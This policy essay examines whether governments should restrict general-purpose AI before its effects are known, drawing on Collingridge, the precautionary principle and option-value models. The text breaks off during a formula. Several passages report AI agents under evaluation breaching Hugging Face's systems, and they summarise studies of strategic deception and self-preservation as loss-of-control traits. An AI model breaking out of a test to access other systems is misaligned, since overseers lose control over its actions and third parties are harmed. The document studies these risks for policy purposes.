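# Whether governments can or should restrict a general-purpose algorithmic technology before its effects are known

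## What restricting a technology in advance means

A government restricts a technology in advance (*ex ante*, in legal terms) when it limits the technology before anyone has shown that it does the harm the government fears. In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, based on evidence the company must provide. A drug is a single product with a stated purpose, but the same artificial intelligence system can draft a contract, write malware or help a pupil with homework, and its makers cannot list everything that people will do with it.

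Whether a government can restrict such a technology early is a separate question from whether it should. A government may have the power to stop a program but no good grounds for doing so, or it may have an excellent reason to stop one but be unable to because ten million people already have a copy. The two questions are still related, because a rule that officials can target and enforce well imposes a smaller burden and so needs less evidence to justify it.

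### The Collingridge dilemma

Most writing on the subject starts from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, and his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and can change it. Early on, they can change it but know too little about its effects to justify the trouble. By the time they know enough, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

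Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. A Royal Commission had examined the dangers of motoring in Britain two years earlier, and its chief worry, as Chesterman recounts in *When to Regulate AI*, was the dust that cars threw up. Today the harms are plain, but cars are hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around them, so changing cars means changing those as well.

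Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency with many exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as conditions that vary separately from case to case. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, and nobody could calculate its accident risks with much confidence. But the danger was concentrated in a small number of plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle, so engineers could add successive layers of protection. The harm from some other new machines was easy to understand because it came by a familiar route, such as exhaust fumes. The article lists AI among technologies so diffuse and hard to define that knowledge and control are both weak.

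### Collingridge's remedy

Genus and Stirling document in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that people cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with his response to it. He did not recommend better forecasting, because forecasts can bring about what they predict. For example, energy planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, which makes the forecast look sound and the alternatives look reckless.

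Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and take little time or money to put right. In practice, that means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, the advice also favors technologies with low fixed costs, since a mistake then wastes less money. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure, all of which applied to nuclear power and the space shuttle.

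Croy doubts that choosing technologies that are easy to correct removes the need to predict. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have decided how much to spend on monitoring it either. Collingridge replied that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems to solve half of the problem. An engineer can tell that a dam is harder to undo than a pump without knowing what either will do wrong, but cannot tell from the dam how much reversibility is worth paying for. Croy ends with a more modest rule that is hard to dispute. Effects can be more or less predictable (those of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of a car in 1908), and while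 little is known about them, at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

### General-purpose and algorithmic technologies

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). People use such a technology across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. The steam engine and the electric motor are standard examples.

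The effects of a general-purpose technology are hard to foresee because thousands of trades use it, and each adapts to it in its own way. The technology also keeps improving, so it will have changed by the time a study of it comes out. Follow-on inventions make forecasting hardest, since much of what the technology will do depends on things other people have yet to invent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of smartphones, whose effects on road safety and on adolescents depended on what people did with them. An inspector could not have found those effects by examining the handset.

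A general-purpose technology is also harder to restrict precisely than a product with one use, such as a pesticide. Banning a technique used for fraud, cancer screening and spelling correction stops all three unless legislators ban only some versions of it. Such partial bans tend to prohibit harmless work while allowing harmful work that has been changed slightly to fall outside the definition. Researchers got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning in this way. A government can instead regulate the uses, which is more precise, but it then has to monitor millions of users rather than a few makers, and it comes into conflict with their liberties more often.

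Algorithmic technologies are also hard to restrict because an algorithm is information, so anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing and send it abroad. In an AI model, the key information is the weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the leading international survey of the evidence, drew on more than 100 experts. It notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring them. By Collingridge's test, publishing a powerful model's weights is therefore among the hardest decisions to correct, and we can know this without knowing what harm, if any, will follow.

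Making a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives a government a few large, visible places to intervene. This leverage may weaken, because developers now get more of their gains from techniques applied after initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) infers that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

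### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Unknown effects" can mean several things. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and their odds. A motor insurer cannot predict which customer will crash, but it can set a premium because long records show what kinds of accident happen and how often. Under *uncertainty*, people can list the outcomes but cannot put odds on them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, treats the course of AI to 2030 as uncertain in this sense. Xavier reports that its scenarios range from a plateau to an acceleration, and that it attaches no probabilities because current evidence cannot exclude any of them.

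Under *ignorance*, the outcome that matters is missing from the list of possible outcomes. The commissioners of 1906 listed dust but not the climate. Chemists thought chlorofluorocarbons were harmless until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that these gases destroy the ozone layer.

The standard method of policy analysis multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and compares the total with the cost of prevention, so it requires known probabilities. Collingridge rejected this method for young technologies because he believed that decisions about them are decisions under ignorance. Governments that share his doubt often turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm is not by itself a reason to delay protection.

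### What is known about AI's effects in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but usefully adds that a bad rule can be as hard to change as a bad technology. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, written for the United Nations, stated more starkly that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group behind the first statement and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two statements should not be treated as independent.

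Some harms from AI are already established. Criminals use it for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common this is. Criminal groups and state-backed hackers use it in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same report found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The risk from biological weapons is less certain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, and it is still unclear how far the practical difficulties of laboratory work would stop novices anyway.

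The evidence has changed most on loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for this. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel reviewed the breach in September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that more capable agents will stay controllable.

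In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of the traits that a loss of control would require, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the danger "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the harm. The studies covered systems only up to mid-2025, and none of them carried over well to real conditions of use. They add that better evidence on the most dangerous traits may be unattainable, because researchers could not responsibly run a realistic enough test. If so, a government that waits for proof of this harm may not get it until the harm has occurred.

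Governments could rely on forecasts when a technology's effects are unknown, but forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics; AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

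The errors ran in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's scenario of extremely rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd's tally is one writer's selection and includes some of his own informal guesses.

These are mostly forecasts of what AI can do, but a government considering restriction needs to know how AI will affect people, and even an accurate forecast of capability would not be a forecast of those effects. The forecasters were more accurate about effects than about capability. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and according to Todd there has been none. The capability errors still matter for timing, because officials who relied on the typical expert would have overestimated how long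 they had to act while the technology was still easy to change.

### From disclosure to a ban

A government that decides to act has a range of measures to choose from. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Restriction | What it does | What officials need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must report what they have built, or what has gone wrong | Very little; the reports are how they learn |
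| Liability | Those responsible for a harm must pay for it | Who should answer for which harms |
| Testing duties | Developers must check for named dangers | Which dangers to look for |
| Conditions on use | People may use the technology, but not for certain purposes or without certain safeguards | Which uses are harmful |
| Licensing | An activity may begin only after an authority has approved it | What counts as safe enough |
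| Moratorium | An activity stops for a time | What the pause should settle |
| Ban | An activity stops with no end date | That no version of it is worth the danger |

Liability is only loosely a restriction in advance, because a court acts after the damage. It works beforehand by making firms careful. The stronger measures also overlap. A licence that nobody can obtain amounts to a ban, and a moratorium may too if it has no exit rule, meaning a stated condition or date on which the restriction eases or ends.

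Restrictions differ in how much a government must know to justify them, and this matters most while knowledge is scarce. Disclosure and testing produce information, so a government can justify them with little evidence, and Chesterman treats transparency as a precondition of effective regulation. A ban based on a technology's effects requires knowledge that nobody has early on, but a ban can also rest on other grounds. Chesterman's example is the argument against letting AI systems decide whom to kill in war. Such systems might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but the objection would still apply because it rests on the view that a human being must answer for the choice.

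A measure that looks strict may also achieve little. After the United States limited stem-cell research in 2001, one of the main results was that American researchers fell behind their colleagues abroad.

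## Arguments for and against precaution when effects are unknown

People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different rules in mind. The philosopher Neil Manson found a common structure in these rules. Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe and build on it in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. A precautionary rule has a damage condition (the kind of harm it covers), a knowledge condition (how much evidence triggers action) and a remedy (anything from more research to a ban), and changing any of these produces a different rule.

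Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*. Some philosophers prefer a rule that covers only catastrophes and requires less evidence because so much is at stake.

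| Version | Harm | Evidence that triggers action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead |
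| Limited to catastrophe | Catastrophe only | In the most lenient form, a bare possibility | Whatever would prevent the catastrophe |

The weak version of the precautionary principle requires little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could take no precautions and still comply, as long as it never gave uncertainty as its reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak version a truism, though he also cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans wanted to be sure that global warming was a problem before taking any step with an economic cost. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that it requires more, because a government that accepts it should avoid any decision method that stalls when the science is uncertain. That counts against relying on cost-benefit analysis for a young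 technology, because the method needs probabilities that nobody has.

The effect of the strong version depends almost entirely on what developers have to prove. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, observes that the rule is mild if they need only show that the likely benefits exceed the likely costs, and severe if they must show that there is no risk of serious harm. A clear advantage of placing the burden on developers is that it gives them a reason to investigate, whereas a firm that may sell anything until someone proves it dangerous is better off not looking for dangers. But nobody can test a general-purpose technology for every purpose, so a heavy burden of proof amounts to a ban on it.

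### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein directs his best-known objection at the strong version. It has four steps:

1. Under the strong rule, a government must restrict any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive.
2. Restricting an activity can also harm health, safety or the environment, because people lose its benefits or turn to something worse.
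3. The evidence for these harms is usually good enough to meet the rule's low standard.
4. The rule therefore forbids the restriction it has just required. It also forbids doing nothing, and everything in between.

Sunstein gives several examples to support the claim that restrictions do harm. Requiring long drug trials protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the United States considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the estimated number of lives saved ranged from five to more than a hundred a year, at a cost of over $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close local water systems and leave people drinking from private wells containing even more arsenic.

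Any of these restrictions might still be right. Sunstein objects that the strong rule cannot help anyone decide. He thinks it seems useful only because people look at one danger at a time. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains and worry more about a new risk than a familiar one of the same size.

The objection gets stronger as the rule requires less evidence. Manson showed this with the most lenient form of the catastrophe rule, in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger it. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The usual answer is that some other god might punish that belief. Similarly, anyone can imagine a precaution ending in disaster. Clarke repeats Manson's example, in which deep cuts to American carbon emissions lead to a depression, then chaos, then dictatorship. When a technology's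 effects are unknown, both sides may have only bare possibilities to argue from.

Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a rule hardly anyone holds, since most versions cover only severe threats and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Defenders of precaution can also cite a European collection of case studies on asbestos and other hazards, but it consists of cases in which governments were too slow to deal with real dangers, so it cannot show how often early alarms were false. Steel adds that a higher standard of evidence does not remove the contradiction, which returns whenever the harms of the precaution also meet that standard.

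Another reply relies on the common moral view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, if a new pesticide would poison people and a ban would only deny them a benefit, the ban is better. Steel answers that a ban is also a government action, so the people it hurts have the same kind of complaint. Clarke doubts that doing harm is always worse than failing to prevent it. If a well-meaning passer-by is about to set off a bomb by accident, it seems right to knock him out with a rock, even though that harms him.

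### Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction of forbidding every option by ranking the options against one another. He starts from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin leads to silly choices in ordinary life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires catching a plane the next day. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the dull job because the plane might crash. Alternative rules also seem just as cautious as maximin. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding an iron compound might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink there. Hansson scores the death of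 the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | If iron would save the lake | If the lake would recover anyway | If the lake would die anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Minimax regret is based on how far each choice could fall short of the best one available in the same circumstances. Under this rule, adding the iron is better, because it could fall short by at most 5 points, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Both rules are cautious, so a decision to be careful does not settle what to do about the lake.

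Gardiner accepts that maximin is often wrong and confines it to decisions that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable odds for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options could have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

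The condition that no reliable odds exist is the easiest for a new general-purpose technology to meet, at least for its gravest dangers. AI forecasts have a poor record, so there is little reason to trust anyone who offers such odds. Harms that are already common enough to be counted don't meet the condition, and a government can return to ordinary cost-benefit analysis for them.

The requirement that people care little about further gains is much harder to satisfy. If a broad restriction on AI delayed a better method of cancer screening by two years, some people would die who could have lived. Clarke finds the same difficulty with genetically modified crops, which some people hope will feed the hungry. Gardiner treats doubts about whether the crops would do this as doubts about whether the gain matters. Clarke thinks this misreads the dispute, since opponents of the crops care a great deal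 about hunger but do not expect the crops to end it. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more generously, to mean that some losses are so bad that no gain could make up for them. That could justify giving up a great deal to prevent human extinction, but it does not help much when an accident might kill ten thousand people and the forgone medicine might have saved as many.

Potential catastrophes are clearly unacceptable, but the cautious option also has to avoid them. One country's ban on a technology achieves very little if developers elsewhere carry on. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make this kind of objection about climate change, the case usually thought to suit Gardiner's rule best. No single decision-maker controls the climate, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without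 carbon emissions would look like. Pushing an ambitious climate policy may also bring to power a government that drops it. The choice is then between two uncertain courses that could both end badly.

According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it can justify precaution. They disagree about what counts as realistic, and Clarke notes that Gardiner admits he has no principled way to draw the line. Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control over AI to be "weakly plausible", which could fall on either side of that line.

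So Gardiner's rule does not support a general restriction on a general-purpose technology, mainly because people would lose too much, but it can still support narrow restrictions. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, the public loses almost nothing, and the refusal guards against an intolerable outcome. The refusal still has to work, and it protects less if other chatbots will answer.

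Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions apply only to easy decisions, where many other rules would lead to the same choice, and that they offer no guidance when precaution requires large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the broader idea that one rule captures what precautionary practices have in common. Both criticisms seem right as philosophy. But an official with a long list of possible restrictions still needs to know which ones are easy to justify, because developers may not adopt even safeguards that require little sacrifice unless prompted.

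### Steel's consistency and proportion

Steel's solution lets governments adjust all three parts of a precautionary rule but limits how they may combine them. Under his consistency requirement, a government may not justify a measure by a version of the principle that also counts against that measure. Under his efficiency requirement, it should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass. Together, these requirements make up what he calls proportionality. In practice, a government would first decide how much safety it wants, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that still meets the consistency requirement.

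Suppose officials adopt the rule "if an activity could cause mass death, ban it" and apply it to advanced AI. A ban could also cause mass death, for example by delaying a vaccine in a pandemic, so it fails the consistency test. The officials could instead require evidence of harm, not just a possibility. The ban would then pass only if there were real evidence that AI would cause a disaster and no comparable evidence that the ban would. Or they could choose a milder remedy, such as mandatory testing of new models for dangerous abilities, since it is hard to see how the tests could plausibly kill large numbers of people.

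Steel's requirements therefore tend to favour mild measures while little is known. Sunstein disagrees with Steel about whether the principle makes sense, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

Steel's method has a weakness when effects are unknown, because its results depend on which dangers people have studied. If researchers have spent years on the ways AI could go wrong and nobody has studied the harm a ban could do, the ban will seem consistent only because the evidence against it is missing. Turner and Hartzell identify the opposite problem, that a government which demands too much evidence before acting cannot use its precautionary rule under uncertainty, the situation the rule was meant for. The European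 Union's long dispute over genetically modified crops shows how much such details can matter once precaution becomes law.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for the opposite default, that governments should let people experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes, and that courts, consumer-protection law, competition and changing habits can deal with problems that do arise.

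Thierer's position assumes that mistakes can be corrected after they appear, without unacceptable harm or expense, which is often true. Critics of precaution also point out that people learned to make many technologies safe by trial and error, so a government that prevents errors may also prevent people from learning how to make a technology safe. The best objection to Thierer is Collingridge's point that a technology is hard to change once it is entrenched. Openly published AI weights are the extreme case because they cannot be recalled.

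Thierer accepts precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but he wants critics to establish this, which they cannot do when the effects are unknown. His rule then has the same fault as the strong precautionary principle, which requires developers to prove that a technology is safe. Each rule decides the outcome in advance by requiring one side to give a proof that nobody could give.

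### Regulating uses

A more moderate proposal is to leave the technology alone and regulate what people do with it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued for this in 2024, when he opposed a California bill on large AI models. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell from the motor how it will be used, so he argued that the law should set standards for blenders and dialysis machines instead.

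This approach fits general-purpose technologies well, and much of the law it needs already exists. For example, fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used AI. Officials also need to know less, since a hospital regulator understands hospitals even if it does not understand neural networks. The approach assumes that harm arises at the point of use, where authorities can identify someone who is able to prevent it and has a reason to obey the law.

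Criminals are an exception, because a law against making biological weapons will not deter someone who already intends mass murder. A government may therefore have to act earlier by restricting the tools. The breach of Hugging Face is a more difficult counterexample, because the AI agents involved were still being evaluated. No customer had put them to use, so rules for particular uses would not have covered them. The electric motor is a poor comparison for such systems, because a motor being tested does not act outside the test site.

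### Resilience

Two other computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept that governments should prepare for harm before it occurs, but more by preparing society than by restricting the technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what AI can do in a laboratory from what people and organisations use it for, which changes slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where errors are dangerous.

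They therefore recommend measures that would be useful in many different futures, such as better defences against hacking, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and public research on risks. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such limits are hard to enforce and leave a society that relies on them vulnerable, because a single leak defeats the policy and nobody has built other defences. They also consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to guide policy.

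The argument depends mainly on speed, because society can adapt only if harms build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. The evidence up to late 2026 is mixed. AI's abilities have outrun most forecasts while its economic effects have stayed small, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. The strongest objection is that some harms do not need wide adoption. A few agents in one company's test can break into another company, and one person with a capable enough model might do great damage before most businesses adopt it. Resilience is a good answer to harms that grow with use, but its value against sudden harms depends on how hard they are to defend against.

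### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody could have known a ball's colour before drawing it.

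Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. Physicists had no control over this difficulty and could not have been sure of it before they did the work. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. In a large population, a few people would want to use such a bomb, so cities would not survive for long.

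Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at preventing it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. If he is right, governments would need far stronger international cooperation and, for dangers such as an easily made bomb, the ability to stop almost any individual anywhere from carrying out an attack. They would have to build that ability before the danger appeared, because there would be no time afterwards. Bostrom also favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but does not recommend halting technology as a whole.

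Bostrom's argument depends on people being likely to draw a black ball and on defence being unable to keep up with it. The thought experiment shows that this is conceivable, not that it is probable, and Bostrom does not claim to have proved it. The most serious objection is Sunstein's, applied to Bostrom's remedy. A system able to watch everyone closely enough to prevent a home-made bomb could also keep a tyranny in power indefinitely. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, but anyone who accepts a bare possibility as sufficient reason to build the system must also accept the possibility of permanent tyranny as a reason not to build it. The argument can favour control only if there is evidence about a particular technology, for instance that an attack is becoming cheap and a defence is years away. It gives more support to watching closely for such signs than to general control in advance.

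### Britain's Locomotive Acts

Critics of precaution often add that the harm it does goes unseen. Unlike the victims of a bad drug, who can sue, the people whom a delayed drug would have saved never learn that it would have saved them. Critics often cite the British law that made a man with a red flag walk in front of motor vehicles, which supposedly caused Britain to lose its early place in the car industry.

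The Locomotive Act of 1861 set speed limits of 10 miles per hour in the country and 5 in towns, and required at least two people to manage a vehicle. In 1865 Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles per hour and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. An Act of 1878 removed the general requirement for a flag and reduced the walker's minimum distance to 20 yards. In 1896 Parliament dropped the walker requirement for vehicles under three tons and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour, which officials then reduced to 12.

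These restrictions applied to a technology whose effects were already known. The vehicles Parliament had in mind were steam traction engines weighing several tons. They broke up road surfaces, strained bridges and frightened horses, and their boilers could burst. In 1834 a steam carriage exploded near Paisley, in Scotland, killing several people. Walking pace was arguably too strict a limit, but there was already evidence of harm.

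The petrol car arrived in Germany in the mid-1880s, two decades after the red flag requirement. The Acts applied to it because they covered vehicles moved by steam or any other non-animal power. Walter Arnold drove a car in Kent at about 8 miles per hour, where the limit was 2, with no one walking in front of him. In January 1896 a court there fined him a shilling for speeding.

Early motoring campaigners blamed the Acts for Britain's late start, and many popular accounts still do. They are partly right, because a car that had to follow a pedestrian was of little use to its owner, and French and German firms were selling cars before 1896. But that period lasted only about ten years, and for most of it hardly anyone in any country bought a car. The economic historian S. B. Saul, in *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), blamed the British industry's weakness largely on the habits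 of its engineering firms, which cared more about design than about cheap production. By 1913 Britain was making roughly 34,000 vehicles a year, fewer than France and far fewer than the United States, but more than Germany, where the petrol car began.

The Acts may have done more to prevent a revival of steam passenger transport. Steam carriages had carried paying passengers on British roads in the 1830s, and such a service could not have competed at 4 miles per hour. Even this loss is uncertain, because high road tolls and the railways had largely driven the carriages out of business before 1861. Makers of the heavy engines Parliament had in mind did well under the Acts and exported them around the world.

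The Locomotive Acts are therefore weak evidence that precaution causes large hidden harms. They did burden motorists, who complained loudly. The burden arose because a broad definition applied a rule about heavy steam engines to light petrol cars, and because Parliament took about ten years to change it.

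## When waiting to learn is worth the delay

Even if the Locomotive Acts did less damage than their critics claim, they deprived motorists of some years of useful driving, and any restriction on a beneficial technology similarly delays its benefits. A delay can still be worthwhile if the government learns enough in the meantime to make a better decision. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when waiting is worthwhile for this reason.

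### Option value

The theory began with decisions about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a government that must decide whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will value it later. The government can still build next year if it waits, but it cannot get the wilderness back once it has built. Preserving the land therefore has extra value, because the government may learn something before it commits. This is a form of option value, which exists even if the government is not averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

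Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it yields 10 in the first period but causes a loss of 60 in the second. Once people have adopted it, they cannot give it up.

Adopting now yields 10 in the first period, followed by an 80% chance of another 10 and a 20% chance of losing 60, so its expected value is 10 + 8 − 12 = 6. Waiting for one period gives up the first 10. But if the government learns in the meantime whether the technology is dangerous, it can adopt only if the technology is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 80% of 10, or 8. An official who asked only whether adopting was better than nothing would adopt now, even though waiting has an expected value 2 higher.

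The answer changes if people can reverse adoption free of charge, or if waiting teaches them nothing.

| | Worth of adopting now | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is permanent, and the danger becomes known after one period | 6 | 8 |
| Adoption is permanent, and the danger stays unknown | 6 | 0 |
| People can reverse adoption, and the danger becomes known after one period | 18 | 8 |
| People can reverse adoption, and the danger stays unknown | 10 | 0 |

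If people can reverse adoption, they collect the first 10 and drop the technology if it proves dangerous, so adopting now is worth 10 + 8 = 18. If waiting teaches nothing, the government faces the same 20% risk in the second period with only one period of benefit left. Adopting then would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so its best choice is never to adopt, which is worth 0.

Waiting is the better choice only in the top row. Delay pays when harm is irreversible and time alone brings knowledge.

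Even then, waiting means a certain loss of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 60, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is more than one in six. If a period of study can miss the danger, waiting beats immediate adoption only if the study would catch it more than five times in six, which is a demanding standard when nobody is sure what to test for. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

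### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

A general-purpose technology spreads through one sector after another, so a government has to decide how quickly it should spread as well as whether to allow it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of this decision with generative AI in mind. It works as follows:

1. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.
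2. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Nobody knows whether it will. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, with a constant chance λ per year.
3. After a disaster, every sector that still uses the technology suffers damage each year, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but each has a probability η of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may find it impossible to stop using language models even if these turn out to harm learning.
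4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.
5. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck.

If μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, then while nothing happens it changes at the rate

μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Odds are easier to follow here because they shrink by the same proportion each quiet year. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If λ is 5% a year, 20 quiet years cut those odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of about 8.4%.

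For the decision to switch, let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g and G the rates at which those outputs grow, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and δ the yearly damage as a multiple of N. In the simplest case, the sector should adopt when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the gain from switching this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracketed term is the size of the loss, which is all the future output the sector could have had from the old technology, plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

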